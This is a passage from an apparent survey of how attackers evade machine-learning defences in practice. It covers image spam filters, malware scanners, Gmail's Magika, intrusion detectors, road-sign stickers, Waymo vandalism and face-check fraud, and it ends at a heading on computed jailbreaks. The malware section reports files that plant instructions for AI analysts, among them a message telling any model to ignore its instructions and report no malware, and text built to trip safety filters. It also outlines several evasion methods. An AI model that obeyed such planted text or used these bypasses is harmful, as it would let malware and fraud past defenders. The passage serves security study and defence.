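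A separate experiment by Yuan and colleagues avoids this bias. They altered 250 ordinary pornographic images in five ways, each at several settings, and tested them on Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Turning an image by 45 degrees hid it much better than turning it by 90 or 180. Green images were the hardest to detect and red ones the easiest, probably because the detectors relied partly on skin colour. Light noise worked about as well as heavy noise. An advertiser could discover most of this by trying a few settings in an image editor.

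The team also searched for computed attacks by looking for images with almost invisible changes that evaded all four detectors. They found none. To check that their software could catch such images, they computed 200 against Yahoo's model, which anyone could download. Yahoo's model missed all 200, while the team's software caught 196. The phishing study by Apruzzese's group had no comparable check, so this is better evidence that attackers weren't using gradients. However, because the team looked only for images that evaded all four detectors, they could have missed one that evaded Yahoo's model but not Google's.

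The advertisers relied heavily on volume. The largest campaign used 1,325 images and 1,314 accounts over three months, and 1,238 of the images were variants of a single picture. Elsewhere on Tieba, 251 users posted one image 4,171 times. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, but 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. Among all the accounts still active, the team identified 377 that had been stolen from ordinary users.

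Advertisers also had to disguise the text in their pictures, because platforms can extract it and search for forbidden words. Email spammers had long misspelt words that filters associate with spam, a strategy that *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) traces to work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley. More than 200 of the Chinese advertisers' images contained coded words. Some used "penguin" for the messaging service QQ, whose icon is a penguin. Others used "vx" for WeChat, because the letter v sounds like the first syllable of its Chinese name and x is the initial of the second. Advertisers also replaced words with emojis or with characters that sound the same, and used hollow or handwritten lettering that software reads poorly. They distorted QR codes too. Of 1,430 codes, 595 were unreadable to a common open-source scanner but still worked in WeChat, the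 app that customers would use.

These counts describe the platforms and filters of 2018. The problem was smaller on Twitter, where the team found six such images among 80,000. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gave advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

### The price of a flagged query

Accounts are one of a spammer's main expenses, and Facebook has tried to raise their cost. Jonathan Gross, an engineering manager at Facebook, explained in the company's recap of a spam-fighting event (Facebook, 2015) that attackers abandon unprofitable campaigns. The company therefore made developer accounts scarce and required extra verification. It also worked on detecting spam sooner, which reduces what a campaign earns.

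Papers on query attacks usually ignore this expense and count all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, distinguish between queries that a filter accepts and queries that it flags as banned content. A harmless holiday photo costs the sender almost nothing, while a flagged picture can cost them the account. They propose this measure:

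cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and each has a base cost of c₀. Q_flagged is the number of queries that are flagged, and each of those has an additional cost of c_flagged.

The measure was applied to known attacks on an image classifier, with the picture's original class treated as the banned one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a set size of change. Some attacks limit the change to the picture as a whole and others limit the largest change to any one pixel value, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

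| Attack | What it limits | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Whole picture | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Whole picture | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Whole picture | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Whole picture | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest pixel change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest pixel change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case because of how the attacks work. Halving the search range puts about half of the test images on the flagged side of the boundary, and so does sampling at random around a point on the boundary.

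Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries with the solution to an old puzzle. Someone with a single egg wants to find the highest floor from which it can fall without breaking, so they have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can likewise start from the accepted picture and move towards the banned one in small steps until the filter flags a picture. With 1,000 possible steps, this takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. The halving search takes about 10 queries, of which about five are flagged. An attacker willing to accept two flagged queries can take large steps first and small ones afterwards, which takes at most about 63 queries.

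The team built this search into RayS and tested both versions on a commercial detector of nude and sexual images. The original needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The stealthy version needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. With the basic cost of a query set at 1, the totals are as follows:

| Additional cost of a flagged query | RayS | Stealthy RayS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 311 |
| 1 | 397 | 390 |
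| 10 | 1,945 | 1,101 |
| 1,000 | 172,225 | 79,311 |

If all queries count equally, as they usually do in research, the original attack is better than the stealthy version. The stealthy version becomes better once a flagged query counts about twice as much as an accepted one. On real platforms, a flagged query probably harms the attacker far more than that. Meta's published rules restricted an account for a day after seven violations, whereas users could upload 1,000 photos to a single album. Debenedetti's team estimated from such rules that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as harmful to the attacker as an accepted one. If an attacker abandons each account after seven violations, the original attack uses 25 accounts for one picture and the stealthy version uses 12.

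The trick is less useful for attacks that limit the overall change to the picture, because these need much finer steps. The stealthy version of OPT reduced flagged queries to 686, fewer than HopSkipJump's 953, but increased total queries to about 1.7 million. It is cheaper than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,000 times as much as an accepted one. The team's estimated range includes ratios that high, but the actual ratio may be lower.

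Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that accepted queries also require accounts. They calculate that a stealthy version of HopSkipJump makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. At ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But X, formerly Twitter, allowed each account 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opened a new account at each daily limit would need about 400 more for the accepted queries.

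Salmani and colleagues adjust the search to how much more a flagged query counts against the attacker than an accepted one. If it counts nine times as much, the attacker tests a picture one-tenth of the way from the accepted end of the range, instead of halfway. The attacker also takes random samples slightly inside the accepted region, so that the filter flags fewer of them. For ratios of 100 and 1,000, Salmani and colleagues report that the new sampling alone made the final change to the picture about 40% smaller for the same weighted total of queries.

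None of these experiments included a platform that punishes or misleads the attacker. The commercial detector returned a result for every query and didn't ban anyone, but it was still harder to fool than the research models. This was partly because real image files store colours as whole numbers, which rules out the tiny adjustments that the attacks rely on. Getting past the detector required visible changes, though the pictures remained recognisable.

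Twelve accounts per picture is also a lot compared with the Tieba campaign, which used about one account per image. A computed picture might be worth the extra accounts if advertisers could post it thousands of times, as they did with one image on Tieba. But the organisers of the largest campaign made more than a thousand variants of one picture, which suggests that they didn't expect any single version to last.

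## Malware and network intrusions that evade learned detectors

A disguised advert has to remain recognisable to customers, but malware can work without anyone looking at it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is as good as the original if it still does its damage. A malware author can therefore change far more than an attacker who alters images. However, the file still has to run, and changing a single byte in the wrong place can prevent that.

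### How a scanner scores a file

A learned malware scanner turns a file into features and a score, as a spam filter does with an email. BlackBerry (2019), which owned the antivirus maker Cylance, calls the software that extracts the features a parser. Cylance's scanner used 7,000 features, including the file's timestamp, the number of sections in it and the pieces of text it contained, according to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), an analysis by the security company Skylight Cyber. A neural network reduced the 7,000 values to 256, then to another 256 and finally to a single score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The scanner did all this without running the file, which is called static analysis.

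After an attacker alters a file, the operating system must still recognise its type, often from its first few bytes, and the program that opens it must still be able to read the rest. Many formats contain lengths, pointers or checksums that have to match the contents. Attackers therefore tend to change only the parts that the computer ignores or merely displays, such as comments, descriptions and unused space. The production study by Google researchers found that most common binary formats can hold more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file.

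### Packing and encryption

Criminals have an older method that hides the working parts as well. Before distributing malware, developers commonly run it through a crypter, a tool that encrypts or scrambles the code, according to a news report reposted on the forum MalwareTips. The resulting file contains a small loader and a block of unreadable data. When the victim opens the file, the loader restores the original program in memory and runs it. Packers work similarly but compress the program. Encrypting the same malware with a new key produces a file that looks different to a scanner but behaves the same.

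Criminals adopted these packing tools to defeat signatures, which are patterns copied from known malware, long before scanners used machine learning. The tools also work against learned scanners because static features describe only the wrapper. A model that has learned to recognise password-stealing code cannot find it in an encrypted block. The model can learn to flag wrapped programs in general, but this causes false alarms because legitimate developers also pack their programs. Monitoring a program's behaviour as it runs is more promising, since the hidden code then has to act.

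Skylight's researchers, who had long experience of getting past such products, write that packing also has drawbacks, because unpacking in stages complicates an attack and causes compatibility problems. But a criminal can use one crypter for many pieces of malware, which spreads the effort across them.

### Harmless text in malicious files

Skylight found a simpler way past Cylance in July 2019. The model was strongly biased towards text found in a popular video game, so Skylight's researchers attached some of it to malicious files. The code in the files didn't change, so they still ran. The score of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, rose from −852 to +999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware types of May 2019. In a larger test, the best version got 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) classified as harmless.

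This is the good-word attack from spam filtering, carried out with much better knowledge of the filter. Cylance stored the network's weights on customers' computers, so the researchers could have computed gradients. Instead, they studied the product until they found a weakness that anyone could exploit. They described themselves as "not AI experts". One of them said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the attack and the write-up took about a week. Reusing the result would have taken far less time. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), stated that even unsophisticated attackers could use the bypass on any program they had.

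BlackBerry disputed that the bypass was universal, and in Cylance's own tests it worked 50% of the time. That rate is still high enough to be useful to an attacker. If each altered file had an independent 50% chance of evading detection, an attacker with three pieces of malware would get at least one through 87.5% of the time.

The company hadn't received advance warning, but it released a fix within three days. It added checks for tampering to the parser, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to make similar attacks harder, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough freedom to evade the scanner. In September, *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that SE Labs, a testing company BlackBerry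 had commissioned, had tried Skylight's technique and others on the new version, and that the scanner had caught every altered file. The announcement doesn't give the number of files. A day later, Skylight reported that its bypass still worked on the home edition.

The Cylance bypass was a demonstration, but criminals were using a similar trick by January 2020. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) describes samples of TrickBot, a program that steals banking details. The criminals had put text from news stories about President Trump's impeachment in the samples' metadata, including the fields for the file's name and description. Trend Micro's researchers found the same approach in Emotet, malware that often installed TrickBot. Vitali Kremez of SentinelLabs, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, helped discover the TrickBot samples.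 He believed the criminals wanted to get past static machine-learning scanners, and compared the trick with the Cylance bypass. By March, the groups behind both programs had switched to news about the coronavirus.

SC Magazine reported at the time that nobody knew how well this worked. It may not have worked as well as Skylight's method, which used text that one particular model associated with harmless software. Few legitimate programs contain articles about impeachment, so a model was unlikely to have learned to treat such text as a sign that a file was safe. The criminals may not have been thinking of machine learning, since crypters commonly insert text from books and news articles to try to make malware look harmless to security software of any kind.

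### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Analysts now also ask large language models what suspicious code does. The model receives the analyst's instructions and the file as one text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A malware author can exploit this by putting instructions to the model in the file. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, which also appears on web pages.

An early example was a Windows program called Skynet, which someone uploaded to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal in June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that it contained a message telling any AI model to ignore its earlier instructions and answer that it had detected no malware. The message failed against both OpenAI models that Check Point tried, o3 and GPT-4.1. The program looked unfinished and printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone, so it may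 have been an experiment rather than a real attack.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in December on a malicious package that did reach the public through npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular tool for checking code, and its files included a claim that the code was legitimate and had been tested. The program never used this text, which was there only for an AI scanner to find. At least one scanner, from the company Koi Security, detected the package by that text. The package had been available since February 2024, and people had downloaded it 18,988 times. The downloads don't show that the text fooled any scanner, since developers can install packages without an AI scanner examining them first.

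A more effective version appeared in June 2026. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. Its author had put text at the top of the file that looked like material AI models must refuse to discuss. The text was meant to trigger the safety filter around the model and stop the analysis before it produced any verdict, rather than to ask for a favourable one.

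Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, tested the file on several models. Anthropic's Claude blocked the analysis in every set-up he tried. Google's Gemini blocked it through the API but identified the malware when he used the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a version of Qwen that he ran on his own computer read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. In some blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the malware when the filter deleted its answer.

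The trick worked on some products, but whether it would get malware past a company's defences depends on how the company's software handles a refusal. The file passes if the software treats a missing answer as a clean result, but if refused files go to another scanner or a person, the attacker gains little and may draw attention to the file. Cohen's tests don't show whether the trick fooled anyone. He notes that ordinary rules could have caught this sample without AI, for instance by flagging that a package supposedly containing only type definitions ran a program during installation.

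### A published model in Gmail's defences

None of these attackers needed gradients. The strongest evidence that gradients can still be a sensible choice against a real product comes from the production study, which Google researchers published in October 2025. It concerns how Gmail checks attachments. Thorough malware scanning is slow, so Gmail first looks for known signatures. Other software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. One of the tools that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file and calculates a probability for each of 113 types. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner, in which case the attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner.

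Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used a model with the same weights. This made a transfer attack unusually easy, because the attacker could develop it against an identical model. The attacker could also do this on their own computer, without sending Gmail suspicious queries that might be detected and get their accounts banned.

The researchers adapted a method that two of them had helped develop for attacking language models. A byte can take only 256 values, so an attacker can't change it by a small fraction as in the earlier examples. The method instead uses the gradient to find the bytes that matter most, tries different values for them, keeps the best result and repeats. When the researchers didn't require files to still open, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika about 90% of the time. They then chose seven common formats and changed only bytes that each format leaves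 free. Reaching the same success rate took 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika examines. With more changes, the attack worked on every file.

Those figures are for Magika alone. To test Gmail's whole system, the researchers used a single malicious PDF, with the Gmail team's permission. They chose one that popular antivirus products already missed, and also had to get it past older tools for identifying file types. They removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail would otherwise have sent it straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to another account the researchers controlled. The file still opened normally on a recent version of Ubuntu Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to add ".pdf" back. The test proves that the attack was possible, but one file is too few to estimate how often it would succeed against the full system.

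The team then looked for a defence. Training a private model from a different random starting point reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 35% at ten changed bytes. However, an attacker could recover most of that loss by training several substitutes and computing changes that fooled them all. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the team trained it to withstand ten changed bytes, and to below 90% for fifteen.

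Gmail instead adopted a method that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model receives them. The scrambling is one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. More rounds would hide the file's patterns from the model too. An attacker can still train substitute models but has to guess the key. In the team's test, an attacker with 512 substitutes and 50 changed bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

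This result offers limited reassurance, because malware authors have no reason to stop at 50 bytes. The researchers acknowledge that the protected model can still fail when an attacker changes many bytes, even at random. Their paper also does not rule out attacks by someone who obtains the private model or can send it very many queries. The defence removes the advantage of having the public copy, which is what the researchers set out to do.

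The paper also addresses the argument that real attackers don't compute gradients. It assumes that an attacker who tries random changes otherwise proceeds like one who uses the gradient. Magika is public, so an attacker could download a copy and test all 1,536 × 255 = 391,680 ways to change one of the bytes it examines. The gradient makes the search faster, but both attacks require the copy. Google's case for a keyed defence therefore doesn't depend on whether attackers compute gradients.

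### Network intrusion detectors

An attacker is much less likely to have a copy of a network intrusion detector, which monitors an organisation's traffic for signs of an attack. Learned detectors typically summarise each connection in features such as its duration and the number of packets (the small units in which computers send data) and bytes in each direction. Their alerts go to the network's administrators, so an outsider usually can't see them. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first released in 2023, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that this lack of feedback and the links between features make computed attacks impractical.

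As an example of the second problem, suppose an attacker sends 11 packets over 10 seconds, so the 10 gaps between them average 1 second. The gradient indicates that a longer connection with shorter gaps would look less suspicious. The attacker can't have both with 11 packets, because the average gap is the duration divided by 10. A 12-second connection with gaps of 0.8 seconds needs 15 gaps and therefore 16 packets. The five extra packets change the packet and byte counts, which may make the connection look more suspicious. Some features depend on the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. Others, such as the protocol number, allow only certain values. If the attacker puts false lengths or flags in a packet, the receiving computer may discard it.

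Many researchers avoid these difficulties by changing the feature values directly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, by the same two authors, does this to test what an attacker with full access could achieve. They tested about 2,200 configurations. When the attack could shift each feature by half its standard deviation, it succeeded less than 30% of the time against a small network with 30 features. It succeeded more than half the time against deeper networks that used all 123 features, even after adversarial training. Computed attacks therefore work when access and realism are no longer obstacles. The small network may be less robust than these results suggest. The authors attribute some of its advantage to a component whose gradient is often zero, which hides the network's errors from a gradient-based attack but doesn't remove them, so a transfer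 attack might still find them.

elShehaby and Matrawy also searched the literature for attacks that an outsider could carry out with real traffic, and discuss three. One pads packets with random bytes. It needs no knowledge of the detector, but it can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect. Another infers the detector's behaviour from response times, processor use and lost packets. These signals also vary with ordinary network load, and collecting enough of them takes a long time, during which administrators may notice the intruder. The third trains a substitute on traffic recorded from hijacked computers and uses it to plan changes in timing, packet counts and sizes. It is the closest to a realistic computed attack, but its developers assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

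The two authors add that detectors change over time. With full access to three kinds of model, they computed attacks on each, retrained the models with another day's data, and tried the same attacks again. The attacks badly reduced the models' accuracy on the first day, but accuracy was back above 90% after one round of retraining. An attacker who needs a day or two to prepare would therefore be working with an outdated model.

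This experiment does not prove that daily retraining alone is an effective defence. It covered three days of artificial traffic from 2018, and the attacker did not try to find changes that would survive retraining. Google's researchers did try this with Magika, by computing changes that fooled several separately trained models at once, and retraining then gave little protection. Nobody has shown that the same method would work with network traffic, where the attacker can change fewer features.

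The claim that computed attacks are impractical is most convincing for a detector that an organisation built itself and keeps private. Many organisations buy their detectors, and a criminal may be able to obtain and study the same product, as Skylight did with Cylance's scanner. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that customers configure such products differently, so a copy may not match the one in use. That would make a transfer attack less reliable but still possible. They also argue that an intruder who can see the detector's output would use trial and error instead of gradients. This is plausible, but evading the detector by trial and error would still be a failure of the detector.

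## Altered road signs and faked faces

A car films a road sign from many distances and angles and in varying light, so a pattern that fools the car's software in one image may fail in the next. Researchers have dealt with this by using more computation. On the street, people have interfered with self-driving cars using traffic cones and eggs, and some criminals get past face checks without showing the camera a face.

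### A sticker that works from many angles

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a method called Expectation Over Transformation, which looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. If the goal is to hide a stop sign, the attacker tries to make this number as small as possible:

average score = [s(t₁(x + δ)) + … + s(t_N(x + δ))] / N

Here x is a picture of the sign and δ is the pattern on the sticker. Each t is a simulated change of view, such as a tilt or a shadow, and s is the model's score for "stop sign" in the resulting picture. The attacker proceeds as follows:

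1. Software generates a batch of random views of the sign with the sticker on it. Some are closer, some are tilted and some are darker.
2. The model scores each view. The attacker computes the gradient of each score with respect to the sticker's pixels and averages these gradients over the batch.
3. The software changes the sticker slightly in the direction that lowers the average score, then repeats the process with new views.
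4. The attacker prints the sticker.

Averaging removes changes that help from only one viewpoint. Suppose darkening a pixel lowers the score by 0.03 from straight ahead but raises it by 0.01 in each of four other views. The average score across the five views rises by 0.002, so the software lightens the pixel instead. The same method works for solid objects if the software simulates them in three dimensions. An image classifier classified a 3D-printed turtle made this way as a rifle from most angles, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

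In the best-known result on road signs, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign. The stickers worked in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. A classifier only has to label the sign in a picture, but a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon reported that the stickers didn't work on common detectors. Researchers then developed patterns to fool detectors too.

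### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three of these newer attacks on cars that anyone can buy. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

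The attacks are called RP2, SIB and FTE, and RP2 is a successor to the 2017 stickers. None of their developers had released the code, so Wang's team rebuilt all three with the developers' advice. The team had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two public models, which makes these transfer attacks. They then tested each car on the roof of a car park, driving it towards the altered signs and checking whether it displayed the sign when the driver needed it.

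The team tried each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, in both cases by hiding the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfers to other models. The published rates also did not reliably indicate which attack would work. FTE had the highest published rate, at 89.8%, and its developers had reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars. RP2 was one of the two attacks that succeeded, although its published rate was the lowest, at 18.9%.

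Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Cars that remember signs

The researchers found that three of the four cars store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, which may explain many of the failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. When they then drove past the empty spot, those three cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

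Research papers usually measure success as the average share of video frames in which the attack works. Suppose a sticker hides a sign in every frame during the first half of the approach and in none during the second. The average is 50%, but a car with this kind of memory detects the sign in the second half and displays it, so the attack fails completely. A fake sign that the car recognises in half the frames has the same average but succeeds completely, because the car keeps it in memory.

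To estimate success against such a car, Wang's team divided the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack works in period i with probability fᵢ, then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

A hiding attack that works 80% of the time in each of five periods has only a 33% chance of working in all five. A fake sign that the car recognises 20% of the time in each period has a 67% chance of being recognised at least once.

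The team applied the first formula to the three hiding attacks, using outdoor measurements on research models. These were white-box attacks, so the attacker had every advantage:

| Attack | Average over all distances | Weakest distance range | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 metres) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 metres) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 metres) | 5.2% |

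FTE's estimated success rate is higher than its rate at its weakest range because a car at 30 miles per hour covers 13 metres in a second and may cross that range before it stores the sign. The formula treats the periods as independent, but a car that has just missed a sign is probably more likely to miss it again a moment later, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. SIB's developers also designed a fake sign. It was less effective than their hiding attack by the usual measure, but its estimated success rate was 87.6% when the car's memory was taken into account.

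Memory can't explain every failed attack on real cars. The one car without it resisted all six stickers, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The low test speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be at normal road speeds. For safety, the team drove at 5 miles per hour, so a car took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour. A car with memory therefore had about six times as long to detect the sign at least once.

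The results also come from attacks whose developers didn't know about the memory. Expectation Over Transformation optimises a sticker's average success across views, so it can produce one that works very well at most distances but fails at one. An attacker who knew how the cars worked would have reason to optimise for the worst distance instead.

### Traffic cones and eggs

An attacker earns no money by making a stranger's car miss a stop sign, and there are simpler ways to interfere with a self-driving taxi. In autumn 2026, a man in Denver repeatedly pulled his car in front of taxis run by the driverless-car company Waymo, trapped them with traffic cones and threw eggs at them, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, writes that a police report covers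 at least 30 eggings since Waymo began offering rides in the city in September.

His motive is unknown. The car is registered to a company that provides cars for Lyft drivers. Lyft competes with Waymo, but this is weak evidence of his motive. The attack took little more than eggs and time, and Waymo put the total cost of the incidents at about $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to bring charges because it saw no damage, although it was still collecting evidence.

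The cones work because the car recognises them correctly. Waymo's software treats a cone as marking a closed area, so a car with a more accurate vision model would stop just as reliably. In effect, the man used the kind of attack that Wang's team found easier, making something appear on the road, but he did it with a real object and no computation. Adversarial training would not help, so defending against this means changing what the car does when someone boxes it in.

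Tangermann mentions earlier protesters who blocked the cars' cameras with cones, as well as fires, slashed tyres and graffiti. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 who had allegedly attacked a Waymo in East Hollywood. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, published the same month, Barmann (2026) described vandalism in San Francisco that left a passenger trapped in danger. None of these incidents involved a computed pattern. Bystanders film incidents like these, but a driver whose car missed a stop sign because of a sticker might never find out why.

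### Replacing the camera feed

Fooling a face check offers a much clearer profit than altering a road sign. Banks and government services let people prove their identity with a phone. The software compares the user's face with a photo on record or on an identity document. It may also run a liveness check, which looks for signs that a living person is present, for instance by asking the user to blink or nod.

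In research on fooling the comparison, the attacker typically wears something in front of the camera. In a well-known example, the 2016 paper *Accessorize to a Crime* used printed glasses frames with computed colours to make face-recognition models take the wearer for someone else. The wearer's own face is still in the picture, so the pattern has to outweigh it from different angles and in different light.

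Two men in China, surnamed Wu and Zhou, avoided all of this when they attacked a government tax platform from 2018. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which cites Shanghai prosecutors, they illegally obtained high-definition photos of other people and used an app to turn the photos into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. They then passed the platform's face check with a phone whose camera they had hijacked, and their group issued fake tax invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). The group's profit would have been much smaller, since a fake invoice sells for only part of its face value.

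An app normally gets camera images through the phone's operating system. On an altered phone, a program called a virtual camera supplies a video file instead, and the app can't easily detect the substitution. The attackers used a virtual camera on customised versions of Android, according to Prompt Risk DB's copy of the entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. ID Tech Wire reported that the phone cost 1,650 yuan, or about $250, and that the platform accepted the videos although nobody was in front of the camera.

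Replacing the camera feed makes a computed patch unnecessary because the attacker no longer has to disguise a face. The video shows the victim, so the recognition model correctly reports a match. The attacker doesn't need to find a gradient, and so doesn't need a copy of the model, a substitute model or any queries. The victim's photo works on any model accurate enough to recognise the victim. The attacker also chooses the angle and lighting when making the video.

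Gradients could become useful to an attacker again if the defender adds a second model to detect generated faces. The attacker could then compute small changes to the video that fool this detector. If the attacker replaces the camera feed, those changes would reach the detector without the losses from printing and filming. There is no mention of this in the fraud cases covered here.

### Fraud with generated faces

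Later cases in China follow a similar pattern. According to the AI Incident Database, police in Hangzhou arrested four people who had animated still photos of faces to break into accounts on major platforms, and who had reportedly earned 200,000 yuan. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, got into 23 accounts on a financial platform and stole 15,996 yuan, or about 700 yuan per victim. He was sentenced to four and a half years. He could hardly have paid a specialist to attack the platform's model with that money.

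Police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 face videos for fraudsters, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). AI writes the summaries in the OECD's incident monitor, so they are less reliable than a court record.

A faked face is often only one part of the fraud. In a case before a court in Changsha, the criminals posed as customer service agents and persuaded victims to install remote-control apps. Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports that an accomplice then used generated faces and authentication codes to reset the victims' payment passwords.

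A Dutch case shows that criminals can also beat the comparison by blending faces. According to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a court in Amsterdam sentenced a 34-year-old man in June 2026 to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for opening 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. Prosecutors had told the court in March that he obtained some of the identity documents by advertising a flat for rent and asking applicants for a copy. According to *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, by the security-training company Brightside, he merged his own features with the photo on each document, which produced a selfie similar enough to pass. It isn't known whether he uploaded these selfies or fed them in through a virtual camera.

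Brightside also describes a Hong Kong group that used the same technique with 21 stolen identity cards. About 30 of its 44 applications for bank accounts succeeded before police arrested eight people in April 2025. Many of the larger figures in circulation come from companies that sell deepfake detection, and Brightside itself warns that they have a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat.

Simple mistakes exposed some of these frauds. The Dutch scheme came to light because one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). In Spain, police arrested a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people in live video checks and obtain digital certificates, which can be used for legally valid signatures. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing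 software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that his face-changing software briefly failed and showed his real face. Fraudsters who avoid such mistakes are less likely to end up in court, so these cases may make the method look clumsier than it is.

The Spanish suspect put a lot of effort into accounts and forged documents. He allegedly used more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, and he built a lighting rig to imitate the security features of genuine documents on his forgeries. The reports don't mention any attempt to compute an attack on a recognition model.

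Replacing the camera feed has also become easier since the tax fraud. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes a ready-made toolkit that passes off prepared photos and videos as a live camera feed during identity checks. A recognition model that resists computed patches does not stop this attack. The service has to verify that the images came from a real camera. According to Brightside, the 2025 revision of the US government's digital identity guidelines makes detecting injected video an objective for its higher levels of assurance.

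## Jailbreaks of chatbots

Someone trying to misuse a chatbot gets much better feedback than a spammer on Facebook or a fraudster facing an identity check, because they can type a request, read the refusal and try again in different words. In 2023, researchers found a reliable way to compute jailbreaks, which people were already writing by hand and sharing online. Companies kept the leading chatbots' weights private, so the researchers used a transfer attack.

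### The computed suffix

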